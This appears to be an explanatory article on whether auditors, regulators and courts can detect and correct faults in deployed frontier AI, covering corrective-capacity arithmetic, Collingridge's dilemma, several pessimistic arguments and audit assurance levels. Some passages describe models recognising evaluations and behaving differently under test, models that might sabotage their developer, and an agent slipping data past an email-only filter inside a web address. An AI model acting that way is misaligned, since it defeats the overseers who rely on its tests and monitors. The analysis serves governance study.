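# Limits of auditing, rollback and enforcement in governing frontier AI

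## What auditing, rollback and enforcement each do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers test these models before release, but some dangerous abilities become apparent only once the public is using the models, and someone then has to correct the deployment. People who study AI policy disagree about whether existing institutions (developers, outside auditors, regulators and courts) can do this reliably through auditing, rollback and enforcement.

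How much anyone can correct depends heavily on where the model is. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and its scheme of outside checks is meant for models whose weights the developer keeps.

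### One fault, from discovery to remedy

In a hypothetical case, a company's own staff test a model's hacking ability and judge it modest, and the company releases it as a hosted model. Within days, customers connect the model to software that lets it work unattended for hours. In that setup, it can find weaknesses in hospital networks and write code to exploit them. Two weeks after release, criminals are using it to break in. To solve the problem, someone has to find the fault, someone has to make the developer act, and the action has to remove the harm.

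The developer has the best view of the fault, since every request passes through its servers, but it can still miss the pattern. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) illustrates its incident-response plan for AI companies with a similar story. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Automated agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable, and political operatives set them to work destabilising a small country's government. The company's security team learns of this from journalists. The paper warns that monitoring staff may have more data than they can sort, must trade false alarms against missed cases, and face skilled attackers who know how to avoid notice.

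Outsiders can look for the fault too, by evaluation or by audit. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. In the invented case, an evaluator would measure how often the model produces working attack code. An auditor would check whether the company really ran the tests it described, whether it ran them with the kind of software customers were likely to attach, and whether anybody was reading the misuse alerts. (Usage varies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count a company's internal reviews as audits as well.)

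Both jobs take access and skill. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, to interview staff, and to be free of commercial pressure from the company they are checking. Even then, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the system and users keep changing what they do with it. An audit that ended the day before release would have described a model without the software that made it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, so a clean evaluation result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

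Once someone knows about the fault, the developer may simply fix it. British and American government testers have found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company voluntarily restores the old request limit and informs the authorities. But a company also has reasons to wait. Pulling a model costs money and damages the company's reputation. The company may also face lawsuits and lose customers to competitors who keep their own models available.

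Enforcement means making a developer comply with a rule, by order, penalty or loss of something it needs. A regulator can order a restriction if the law gives it power over this kind of model and this kind of harm. A court can uphold the order or award damages to the hospitals. Either way, the threat has to be credible. Suppose a month offline would cost the company $40 million, while the regulator can fine it $10 million and has even odds of winning in court. The expected fine is $5 million, so a company that weighed only those two sums would leave the model running. Larger fines, better odds of winning in court, liability to victims or the loss of a big customer would change the calculation.

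The remaining step is rollback, which means undoing a deployment by returning to an earlier version, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The developer must still control the model to do this, as it usually does when the model is hosted. It can then choose among measures ranging from blocking a few users to a full shutdown. Fixes after deployment usually disrupt the work of people who rely on the model. In the 2023 story, the company exempts pre-approved, safety-critical customers such as emergency services from its new limit. Everyone else waits several months while the company identifies the attackers and adds restrictions and tracking to prevent a repeat.

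If the company in the invented case had published the weights, the same discovery and court order would achieve much less. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their plan because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for those models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of released weights spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

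The chance that all this succeeds is the corrective capacity of the institutions involved. It is a product:

corrective capacity = P(someone finds the fault) × P(someone makes the developer act, given that the fault is known) × P(the action works, given that the developer acts)

If each factor were 0.8, for illustration, the product would be about 0.51. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) suggests multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a similar rough measure when no better number exists. This measure has no separate term for enforcement, which matters whenever a developer knows about a fault and would rather not act on it.

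A single product also doesn't account for repeated attempts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that runs until the goal is reached. In such a loop, people can notice that a fix has failed and try again, and the second attempt may succeed. The loop breaks down when signals lag behind events, when the people in charge cannot decide, or when they intervene at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

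### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish between "control" and "oversight", which policy documents often use as synonyms. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs. Oversight is a matter of management or governance, or it happens after the fact, or both. For example, a filter that blocks attack code as the model produces it is control, while a regulator's inquiry into last month's break-ins is oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is also oversight even though it happens before release, because the testers' findings protect nobody until someone changes the system.

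Under this division, auditing and enforcement are both forms of oversight, while rollback is a control that an oversight decision triggers. Oversight can prevent harm only if there is a working control to trigger, so a correct audit and a firm regulator achieve little against a company that cannot restrict its own model.

Oversight has limits even when the control works. According to Manheim and Homewood, it requires at minimum the ability to detect failures. Its value also depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm. Banks can reverse some fraud because they catch the transaction in time and send the money back. In the hospital case, a rollback stops the model from helping with further attacks, but it does not retrieve patient records that criminals have already copied or delete attack code they have saved. Some harms also happen faster than any person can understand and react to them,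 and a break-in may take minutes while an inquiry takes months. Oversight after the event can still be useful because it gives managers a reason to be careful next time, helps the company avoid a repeat and warns other firms.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about the harms, present or future, and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could have reshaped its design and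 use fairly easily, but no one could have predicted air pollution from mass motoring or the effects of lead in petrol. Now the effects are easy to see, but roads, suburbs and supply chains make them hard to change.

Collingridge called this hardening "entrenchment". Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) highlight other obstacles that Collingridge identified and later writers tend to skip. Competition can narrow the options, because rivals race to improve the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Scale is another obstacle, because projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct.

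Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may fix an ineffective rule in place, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The hospital case shows the same tension on a small scale. At two weeks, few customers depend on the model and withdrawing it would cause little disruption, but the evidence may be a handful of break-ins that investigators cannot yet trace. At two years, the evidence would be much better, but the hospitals' own security staff might be using the model to find and repair weaknesses, so a shutdown would hurt the hospitals too.

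Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and put it right, both at little expense. Hosting a model keeps more options open than publishing its weights. Staged release, in which the developer tries out partial access before a full open release, lies between the two. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the methods worth developing. The paper also notes that open weights have the advantage of allowing more open research and testing.

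Croy thought the advice incomplete. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict at the start. Croy answered that with most technologies people are somewhere between ignorance and hindsight, and can make partial predictions that improve with experience. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This objection has some force for AI, because a developer releasing a new model can learn from the misuse of the previous one, although a large jump in ability makes the comparison less useful.

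Past technologies also provide evidence against the strongest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and argues that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later, because regulators understood how exhaust gases do harm. Regulators knew less about the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power, since serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but control was strong. Fairly few operators ran the systems, all technically competent, engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle.

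According to the article, regulation that arrives late can still catch up, but only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that are hard to regulate because their risks depend so much on what people choose to do with a general capability. Frontier AI only partly fits this group. Its development resembles that of nuclear power, since a few companies with large data centres develop most hosted frontier models, but its uses are as scattered as those of a smartphone.

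### Structural and contingent limits

Some of these limits are contingent, meaning that more money and political will could remove them, while others are structural and would remain even then.

In the hospital case, if the regulator employs only two engineers who can read an AI company's logs, that is a contingent limit, because a larger budget would fix it. A law that gives no one the power to order a model's withdrawal is also a contingent limit, since a legislature can pass a new one. Copies of published weights on thousands of private machines are a structural limit, because no budget would let an agency find and erase them all.

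Other cases are harder to classify as structural or contingent. At the highest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform such an audit, and the paper calls for research to make it possible, but funding that research would not guarantee its success. The ageing of audit findings is also a mixed case, because continuous monitoring would reveal changes to the system sooner, but some uses will still surprise everyone. Competition between countries looks structural to a single government, which cannot bind foreign developers on its own, but contingent to anyone who thinks governments could reach an agreement.

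Whether a limit is structural or contingent does not determine how serious it is. Ignorance about the future is about as structural as a limit can be, yet airlines became safe despite it. A contingent limit can last for decades if nobody with the power to remove it has a reason to. Structural pessimists, who hold that existing institutions cannot govern frontier AI even with political will, therefore have to show that structural limits exist and that they are large enough to prevent correction even after governments have dealt with the contingent ones.

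## The argument that the combined limits make frontier AI ungovernable, and its critics

Oybek Khodjaev makes an especially sweeping case for structural pessimism. In "Beyond Control", a series of twelve essays he self-published between February and May 2026, he argues that existing institutions could not correct frontier AI deployments "even if political will existed". Khodjaev is an independent author who runs INVEXI, an advisory firm in Tashkent, and used to be a senior bank manager and the deputy governor of Uzbekistan's Samarkand Region. He draws heavily on that career and on the history of other institutions, including Soviet planning and the banks before 2008.

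### Khodjaev's three limits

Khodjaev calls the limits institutional, sovereign and material. The institutional limit is a mismatch between regulators' job and their means of doing it. In the opening essay, Khodjaev compares AI governance with the last years of the Soviet Union, when officials kept up an appearance of control over a system they could no longer steer. In an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, an online outlet, he argued more specifically that regulators need technical understanding, speed and legitimacy, and that gaining more of one tends to leave them with less of another. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator who wants to understand the models has to rely on the industry and loses independence. A regulator who skips consultation to save time ends up with rules that are easier to challenge.

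Khodjaev says he first saw this in the mid-1990s, when he ran the securities division of an Uzbek bank. The bank became the country's largest issuer of bills of exchange. Many counterfeits appeared before anyone had built a system to verify the bills, and he wrote recommendations to the central bank about problems the official rules did not cover.

The sovereign limit, which Khodjaev calls "sovereign override", is that a state can set a safeguard aside when it gets in the state's way. *The Pattern Closes* (Khodjaev, 2026) illustrates this with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for lethal weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon demanded that it drop all such restrictions for lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and within hours the Pentagon had designated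 the company a supply-chain risk and begun phasing out its products. The military kept using Claude in active operations during this time because it could not quickly replace a system it had built into its work.

The example supports Khodjaev's point about dependence. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that states cannot make developers act, since it shows how much pressure a government can put on a company in an afternoon. The government lacked the political will to use that pressure for safety.

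The material limit is access to computing power. Khodjaev argues that for most countries sovereignty over AI is a legal fiction, because the chips, data centres and energy it needs belong to somebody else. This limit is severe for Uzbekistan but much weaker for the United States, so it does not by itself show that frontier AI is ungovernable.

In a synthesis of the series, Khodjaev claims that the three limits multiply each other's effects. When all three are active, he writes, corrective capacity falls below a workable level rather than declining gradually.

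Much of his confidence in this comes from timing. *The Correction Window* (Khodjaev, 2026) defines a correction window as the time between when people with authority can see that a system is failing and when the consequences become irreversible. After the 2008 financial crisis, the window stayed open long enough for American legislators to spend two years on a new banking law and for regulators to spend a decade implementing new capital rules. Drug regulation builds the window into the approval process. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were insufficient, while dozens of other countries allowed its sale. Nuclear inspectors have time because an enrichment plant takes years to build.

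Khodjaev concludes from these cases that governance works when institutions can punish misrepresentation, halt a product and inspect it independently. He judged in March 2026 that AI regulators could do none of the three. He calls these gaps structural, even though a legislature could in principle fill them, because he thinks the window for correction is closing faster than legislatures work. Companies release new models every few months. As banks, hospitals and ministries adopt them, important decisions gradually pass from people to automated systems, a shift he calls "agency transfer". The people who could do the job without AI then leave or lose the skill, and going back gets harder each time. The essay describes the correction window as measurable but does not measure it for AI. It relies instead on the contrast between releases that take months and earlier reforms that took years.

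One of the essay's own examples suggests a more hopeful reading. Until September 2003, each branch of an Uzbek bank held its own account at the central bank, so a bank could report healthy totals while some of its branches had almost no money to make payments. Twelve years of better reporting rules had not solved this, but switching to one account per bank did, because it made the shortfall hard to hide. The state changed a system that every bank had to use, so it did not need to persuade each one. Khodjaev told World Geostrategic Insights that his was "not an argument that governance is impossible", and he expects courts, insurers and some other bodies to keep a degree of influence, which is a weaker position than a collapse towards zero.

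### Multiplying the chances

Simple arithmetic can test the claim about multiplication. In shorter notation, corrective capacity is

C = a × e × r

where a stands for finding the fault, e for making the developer act and r for the action working. The values in this table are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Illustrative case | a | e | r | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
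| A second, independent auditor joins | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Every step is fairly reliable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Detection and enforcement are perfect, but nothing can undo the release | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic supports part of what Khodjaev says. If auditing, enforcement and rollback each work half the time, the chance of correction, C, is one in eight. To raise it to 90%, each step would have to work about 97% of the time. If two auditors each have an even chance of finding the fault and make their mistakes independently, both miss it a quarter of the time, so the chance of detection, a, rises to 0.75. But C rises only from 0.125 to 0.19, because enforcement and rollback are as weak as before. If both auditors run the same tests, most of this gain disappears.

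Because C is the product of a, r and e, it is zero if any of them is zero. For harms from weights that thousands of strangers have already copied, r is close to zero, so better audits or a tougher regulator would barely change C. Improving the weakest step usually raises C the most. If a and e are 0.9 and r is 0.2, C is about 0.16. Perfect detection would raise a by 0.1 and bring C to 0.18, while raising r by the same amount would bring C to 0.24.

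The formula is exact because e and r are conditional on the steps before them. Measuring the three rates separately and multiplying their averages assumes that the rates are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose half of all faults occur at cooperative companies with hosted models, where each step works 90% of the time, and half at secretive companies that publish their weights, where each step works 10% of the time. Each rate averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a C of 0.125. The true figure is about 0.37, because the cooperative companies correct most of their faults.

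The error can also go in the opposite direction. Collingridge's dilemma implies that faults become easier to see as they become harder to undo. Suppose half of all faults are at an early stage, where a is 0.1 and r is 0.9, and half are at a late stage, where those values are swapped. If e is 0.5 throughout, the three averages are again 0.5 each, but the true C is only 0.045. The same averages are therefore consistent with institutions correcting more than a third of faults or fewer than one in twenty.

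If all three chances fall together from 0.8 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.5, C falls from 0.51 to 0.34, 0.22 and 0.13. These losses are steep, but each is smaller in absolute terms than the last. Khodjaev needs a further premise to show a collapse, because none of this produces one.

One candidate is a threshold below which correction is no longer worth attempting, which his synthesis mentions. That threshold would need a justification, because a regulator who corrects one fault in eight still spares the public some harm. Feedback between the steps is more promising. If companies see that regulators rarely act, they may stop looking for faults or reporting them, which lowers a. If correction is slow, customers come to depend on the model, which lowers r and makes regulators more reluctant to order a shutdown. This feedback could produce a real collapse, and agency transfer is Khodjaev's best reason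 to expect one. The argument would then depend on how quickly dependence grows compared with how quickly institutions respond, which only evidence about actual deployments can settle.

Khodjaev's limits also do not match the steps in the formula one to one. Institutional weakness lowers both a and e, an override by the state lowers e, and a lack of computing power lowers e and r, mainly in countries that rely on foreign developers. Limits that act on the same step may overlap. For example, if a regulator in Tashkent has no leverage over an American company, a shortage of engineers to draft the order makes little further difference.

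Finally, repeated attempts improve the odds. If each attempt had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 74% of the time. In practice, though, the harm would continue until an attempt succeeded, and whatever made the first attempt fail would often make the second fail too.

### Koonin's constraints on governing development

Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, reaches a narrower conclusion from different premises in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He separates the use of AI within a country, for example in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, from the development of ever more capable models around the world. He thinks use can be regulated and points out that it already is. He is pessimistic about regulating development, where he sees constraints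 of verification, national self-interest and beneficial uses.

Koonin compares the verification of AI with that of nuclear and biological weapons. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can detect. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinates its own population before an attack leaves traces. Koonin finds no equivalent for AI, because the chips are on general sale, the methods are published, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented servers looks from the outside like weather forecasting.

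Self-interest matters because countries tend to keep agreements as long as compliance requires little sacrifice. Koonin cites the climate agreements made at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, whose signatories withdrew, revised their targets or reported compliance while emissions kept rising. He expects AI to be harder, because a country that holds back gives up military advantage as well as money. Compliance would also be uneven, because outsiders could check whether an open democracy was keeping its commitments but would have to trust a closed state's claims.

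The remaining constraint is that AI is useful. Few people lose much when their government forgoes nuclear weapons, but a government that held back AI would face oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers who wanted it. Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them for long. He answers the objection that many Americans already oppose AI by saying that they mostly object to particular uses, such as automated hiring or policing, rather than to American leadership in developing it.

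The verification argument is strongest for models below the frontier. A 70-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards, and the clusters that train the largest models are huge, expensive and owned by a few well-known companies. Governments may also be able to use advanced chips as a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or service that regulators can control and developers need. Koonin's picture of a dangerous laboratory in a bedroom fits people who modify or run published models better than it fits people who train new frontier models.

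His constraints also apply mostly to preventing a model from being built. A regulator does not have to search the world for hidden data centres to correct a model that is already on sale. In the hypothetical hospital case, everyone knows which company runs the model, and investigators can ask the company for its logs.

One part of the argument does apply to correction. Bank supervisors have power because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin argues that an AI company that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its weights. Any of these would lower e, and publishing the weights would also lower r. But these moves are expensive. A company that moves abroad still wants domestic customers, whom the regulator can reach through rules on use, and a company that publishes its weights loses much of what it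 could have charged for access. Koonin says the constraints "counsel realism" and not despair, and he recommends transparency rules and stronger defences instead of attempts at global control.

### Oversight of more capable models

Another pessimistic argument is that even if an institution can correct today's models, its tools become less effective as models improve, and some fail when people most need them. Liability becomes harder to apply when an autonomous system built from several companies' products causes a loss through a long series of steps, because the victim cannot show whose decision was responsible. Self-regulation works while companies lose little by restraining themselves, and fails when a company could win a market by abandoning restraint. International monitoring has a similar weakness, since the country closest to a breakthrough has the most to gain by leaving. Limits on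 computing power should last longer because chips are physical objects, but better algorithms get more out of each chip.

Auditors and testers cannot keep up with the number of possible sequences of tool use by adding staff. A model that chooses among 10 tools at each of 5 steps has 100,000 sequences, and one that chooses among 20 tools at each of 10 steps has about 10 trillion.

But testers do not have to try every sequence. If a fault shows up in 1% of realistic uses, 300 random trials will reveal it about 95% of the time, however many sequences exist. Sampling works poorly when the fault is very rare or the trials do not resemble real use. If the fault shows up in one use in a million, 300 trials would find it only about 0.03% of the time. More capable models make both problems worse, because people trust them with tasks where a single rare failure can be disastrous, and because the models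 can recognise a test. The trend is therefore a reason to expect audits to become less likely to catch some kinds of fault, but not all.

The argument also depends on how fast oversight improves relative to the models it covers, so it needs evidence about both. Auditors can use AI to read logs and generate test cases, and a regulator can hire, learn and obtain new powers. If oversight still improves more slowly than the models, the capacity to correct problems will shrink. It would then be sensible to prepare replacements before the current tools stop working and to avoid relying on several tools with the same weakness. Such a decline would be a reason for urgency, but it would not show that governance is impossible.

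### Rice's theorem

In *The Two Boundaries*, Alan McCann (2026) uses Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem to argue that one common form of AI governance cannot be complete. The argument concerns the actions that AI systems take in the world, such as sending messages or changing databases.

Rice's theorem is about properties of the function a program computes, rather than its code. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

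No algorithm can determine for every program whether it obeys a rule such as "never send patient records outside the hospital". Suppose a perfect checker for that rule existed. For any program, someone could build a second program that runs the first in isolation and sends out the records if the first finishes. The second program would break the rule exactly when the first finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

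McCann applies this to AI agents that write and run code. Whether a program's actions comply with a policy is a non-trivial property of what the program does, so no tool can decide it for every program. Any tool must therefore miss some violations, block some harmless programs, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to check. A program that only adds two numbers, for example, sends no records anywhere. A cautious checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it will reject some safe ones too. As McCann acknowledges, developers can also restrict agents to a simpler language in which the question has a computable answer. And any system with fixed limits on its inputs, memory and running time has finitely many behaviours, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking all of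 them, although the computation required in practice can be enormous.

Oversight also does not need certainty. The theorem rules out a universal checker that is never wrong, but it is compatible with *a* = 0.99 for the systems that companies build. It also applies to the software in banks and aircraft, which regulators govern tolerably well without deciding every property of every program.

McCann's own remedy is to give the AI system no direct means of acting. It would submit each intended action as a request in a fixed format, and a gate would check whether the system had permission before carrying out the action. In McCann's example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, but a filter inspects only the emails. The agent can look up sensitive data and send it out inside a web address. A gate that handled every request would at least cover the browser too. Checking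 permission for such a request is a simple computation, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

The gate can only enforce its policy, and a permitted email can still contain something harmful. McCann also says that most existing agent software would need rebuilding. The hospital case poses a more basic problem. A gate inside a law-abiding customer's system would stop that customer's agent from scanning hospital networks, but criminals who write their own agent software would leave it out. The developer could still block the criminals' requests to a hosted model with filters that judge one exchange at a time. McCann concedes that such filters avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem, but says they fail because nobody can fully specify "harmful" in ordinary language.

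The paper also calculates how small gaps compound. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of using an uncovered route, the chance of at least one uncovered action after n actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. An agent that repeats one covered task a thousand times may never leave the covered routes, while an attacker who knows about the gap will use it at once. An uncovered action is also not necessarily harmful. The same formula can also favour the overseers. If each break-in independently had a 1% chance of alerting an investigator, a campaign of 100 break-ins would have a 63% chance of alerting one.

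### The pace of institutional change

Khodjaev's most plausible path to a collapse assumes that society comes to depend on AI before institutions can respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

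Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI along two axes: how seriously people take its potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption, so they focus on slowing capability. Defenders of the status quo take the bottlenecks seriously and want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label did not deny that AI could have large effects.

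Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how regulators could make trials faster. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

If they are right about pace, r should stay higher for longer than Khodjaev expects. A hospital that takes five years to reorganise its work around a model can still abandon the model in the second year. The delay helps much less against misuse, because the criminals in the hospital case need no procurement process or staff training. Regulators are organisations too, so whatever slows adoption may also slow their efforts to correct problems. The piece, which announces a new research organisation called STABL and sets out its worldview and plans, does not measure how quickly dependence on AI is growing.

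Its most useful addition may be that corrective capacity (C) leaves out society's resilience. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central to managing the risks. A hospital that repairs its software promptly and keeps offline backups will suffer less from an attack whether or not anyone withdraws the model. Governance could therefore succeed to some extent even where C is low.

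### Six institutions compared

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost tests the question against six existing institutional arrangements, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities. Legitimacy and corrigibility come up repeatedly in the results. Legitimacy means that the people subject to decisions receive public reasons they could reasonably accept. Corrigibility means that somebody outside the system has the authority and the means to correct, constrain or halt it. The other four qualities are accountability, resilience under stress, whether decisions are made at the right level of government, and "non-domination", the power of affected people to contest decisions.

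The table shows three of the six ratings and the total number of weak ratings. It runs roughly from systems that overseers can easily understand to systems that may outstrip their overseers. It includes nuclear inspection because people often propose it as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 3 |
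| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 3 |
| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strained | Strained | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Failing | Strained | 4 |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies | Failing | Strained | Failing | 6 |

Rost concludes that corrigibility depends largely on institutional design, while legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently. Rost suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works inside, but people cannot accept or contest a reason they do not understand. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices and rates as strong on corrigibility because it can recall them. It also lets manufacturers agree in advance on the range of changes they may make to a device, and requires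 a new review for changes outside that range. The UK institute evaluates far more capable systems but fails on corrigibility because, according to Rost, it lacks the legal power to block a release or demand changes, which Parliament could give it.

This suggests that legislation can affect e in the formula even when the technology is advanced. The evidence is thin, though. A single analyst devised the framework and made all 36 ratings. Legitimacy is rated strained or failing in four of the six cases and corrigibility in three, a difference of only one case, or two if nuclear inspection is excluded. Non-domination stands out more, with five weak ratings.

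Rost also acknowledges that the most capable systems in the sample have the youngest and weakest institutions. The FDA has been regulating since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Six cases cannot show whether capability or institutional immaturity causes the strain, and the upward trend nearly vanishes if the voluntary commitments are excluded. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other analysts to test.

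The pessimists' best reply, from the same paper, is that the power to halt a system is useless if nobody knows there is a reason to halt it. Frontier models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and says that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. A court or legislature can force a company to disclose what it knows, but that may not solve this problem, because even an evaluator with full access to a model's weights and training records might be unable to predict how it will behave in real use. Mandatory evaluation would not be enough either. If a new law raised e and r to 0.9 but models that behaved well under test kept a at 0.1, C would be only about 0.08.

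The reply is serious, although a model that recognises a test may still fail to hide a dangerous ability from it. People other than evaluators also find faults. Victims report break-ins, security researchers trace them, and developers can search their logs for what a model did outside tests. A regulator who learns of a fault this way can still prevent the next break-in, but only after somebody has been hurt. The reply therefore has most force for harms so large or permanent that they must not happen even once.

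## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

Outside auditing is a common proposal for finding faults that a developer misses or would rather not look for. Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version in January 2026, but much of what they describe does not exist yet. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, both to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight and because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

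### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Higher levels generally cost more and take longer because the auditor checks more claims directly.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information that the company gives them, and their conclusions are mainly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They count a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first examples. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against the company's intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible"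 for the models in use that summer, and Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. A reviewer in this position can say whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but still has to trust the company about much of that evidence, including whether anything important is missing.

Level 2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor sees more non-public information than at level 1, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. In the hospital case, a level 1 auditor might check the company's test of the model's hacking ability. A level 2 auditor would also want to know who could have delayed the release, whether the misuse team knew what software customers would connect to the model, and how staff were using the model internally. The auditor could then draw conclusions about how the company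 manages risk, but a determined company might still be able to hide something.

At level 3, the auditor would directly verify more of what a level 2 auditor takes on trust, across the company's full range of systems, procedures and risks. Confidence in the findings would depend less on the company's honesty, though the company could still deceive the auditor. The auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter only at level 4.

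Brundage and colleagues think that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Auditors would need to examine weights, training records and other secrets without making them easier to steal. An AI system could analyse material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary, but the auditor would need grounds for trusting the summary. Very few outsiders have had close to this much access. Some government institutes have seen models' written reasoning and internal company documents, but access to the models' inner workings remains rare. Brundage and colleagues recommend early trials, starting with level 3.

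The hardest part of an audit may be showing that the company has disclosed everything. An auditor can check a company's figure for training compute against its records, but can't tell from accurate records of one training run whether there was a second run that the company never mentioned. A developer might also use a dangerous system only internally, where no customer would notice it.

Even a level 4 audit would leave out some risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and found that it covered every case involving both frontier AI and very significant harm. But they deliberately exclude slower changes, such as the loss of skills as people hand over analytical work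 to AI. Khodjaev's prediction of a collapse depends on this kind of change, which these audits would not measure.

### Access, expiry, payment and staff

Developers currently set most of the terms of independent audits. They usually grant non-public access through individual, confidential contracts, and they can influence what evaluators examine, when the work happens and what the public learns about it. Developers' published reports often omit the evaluators' methods and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

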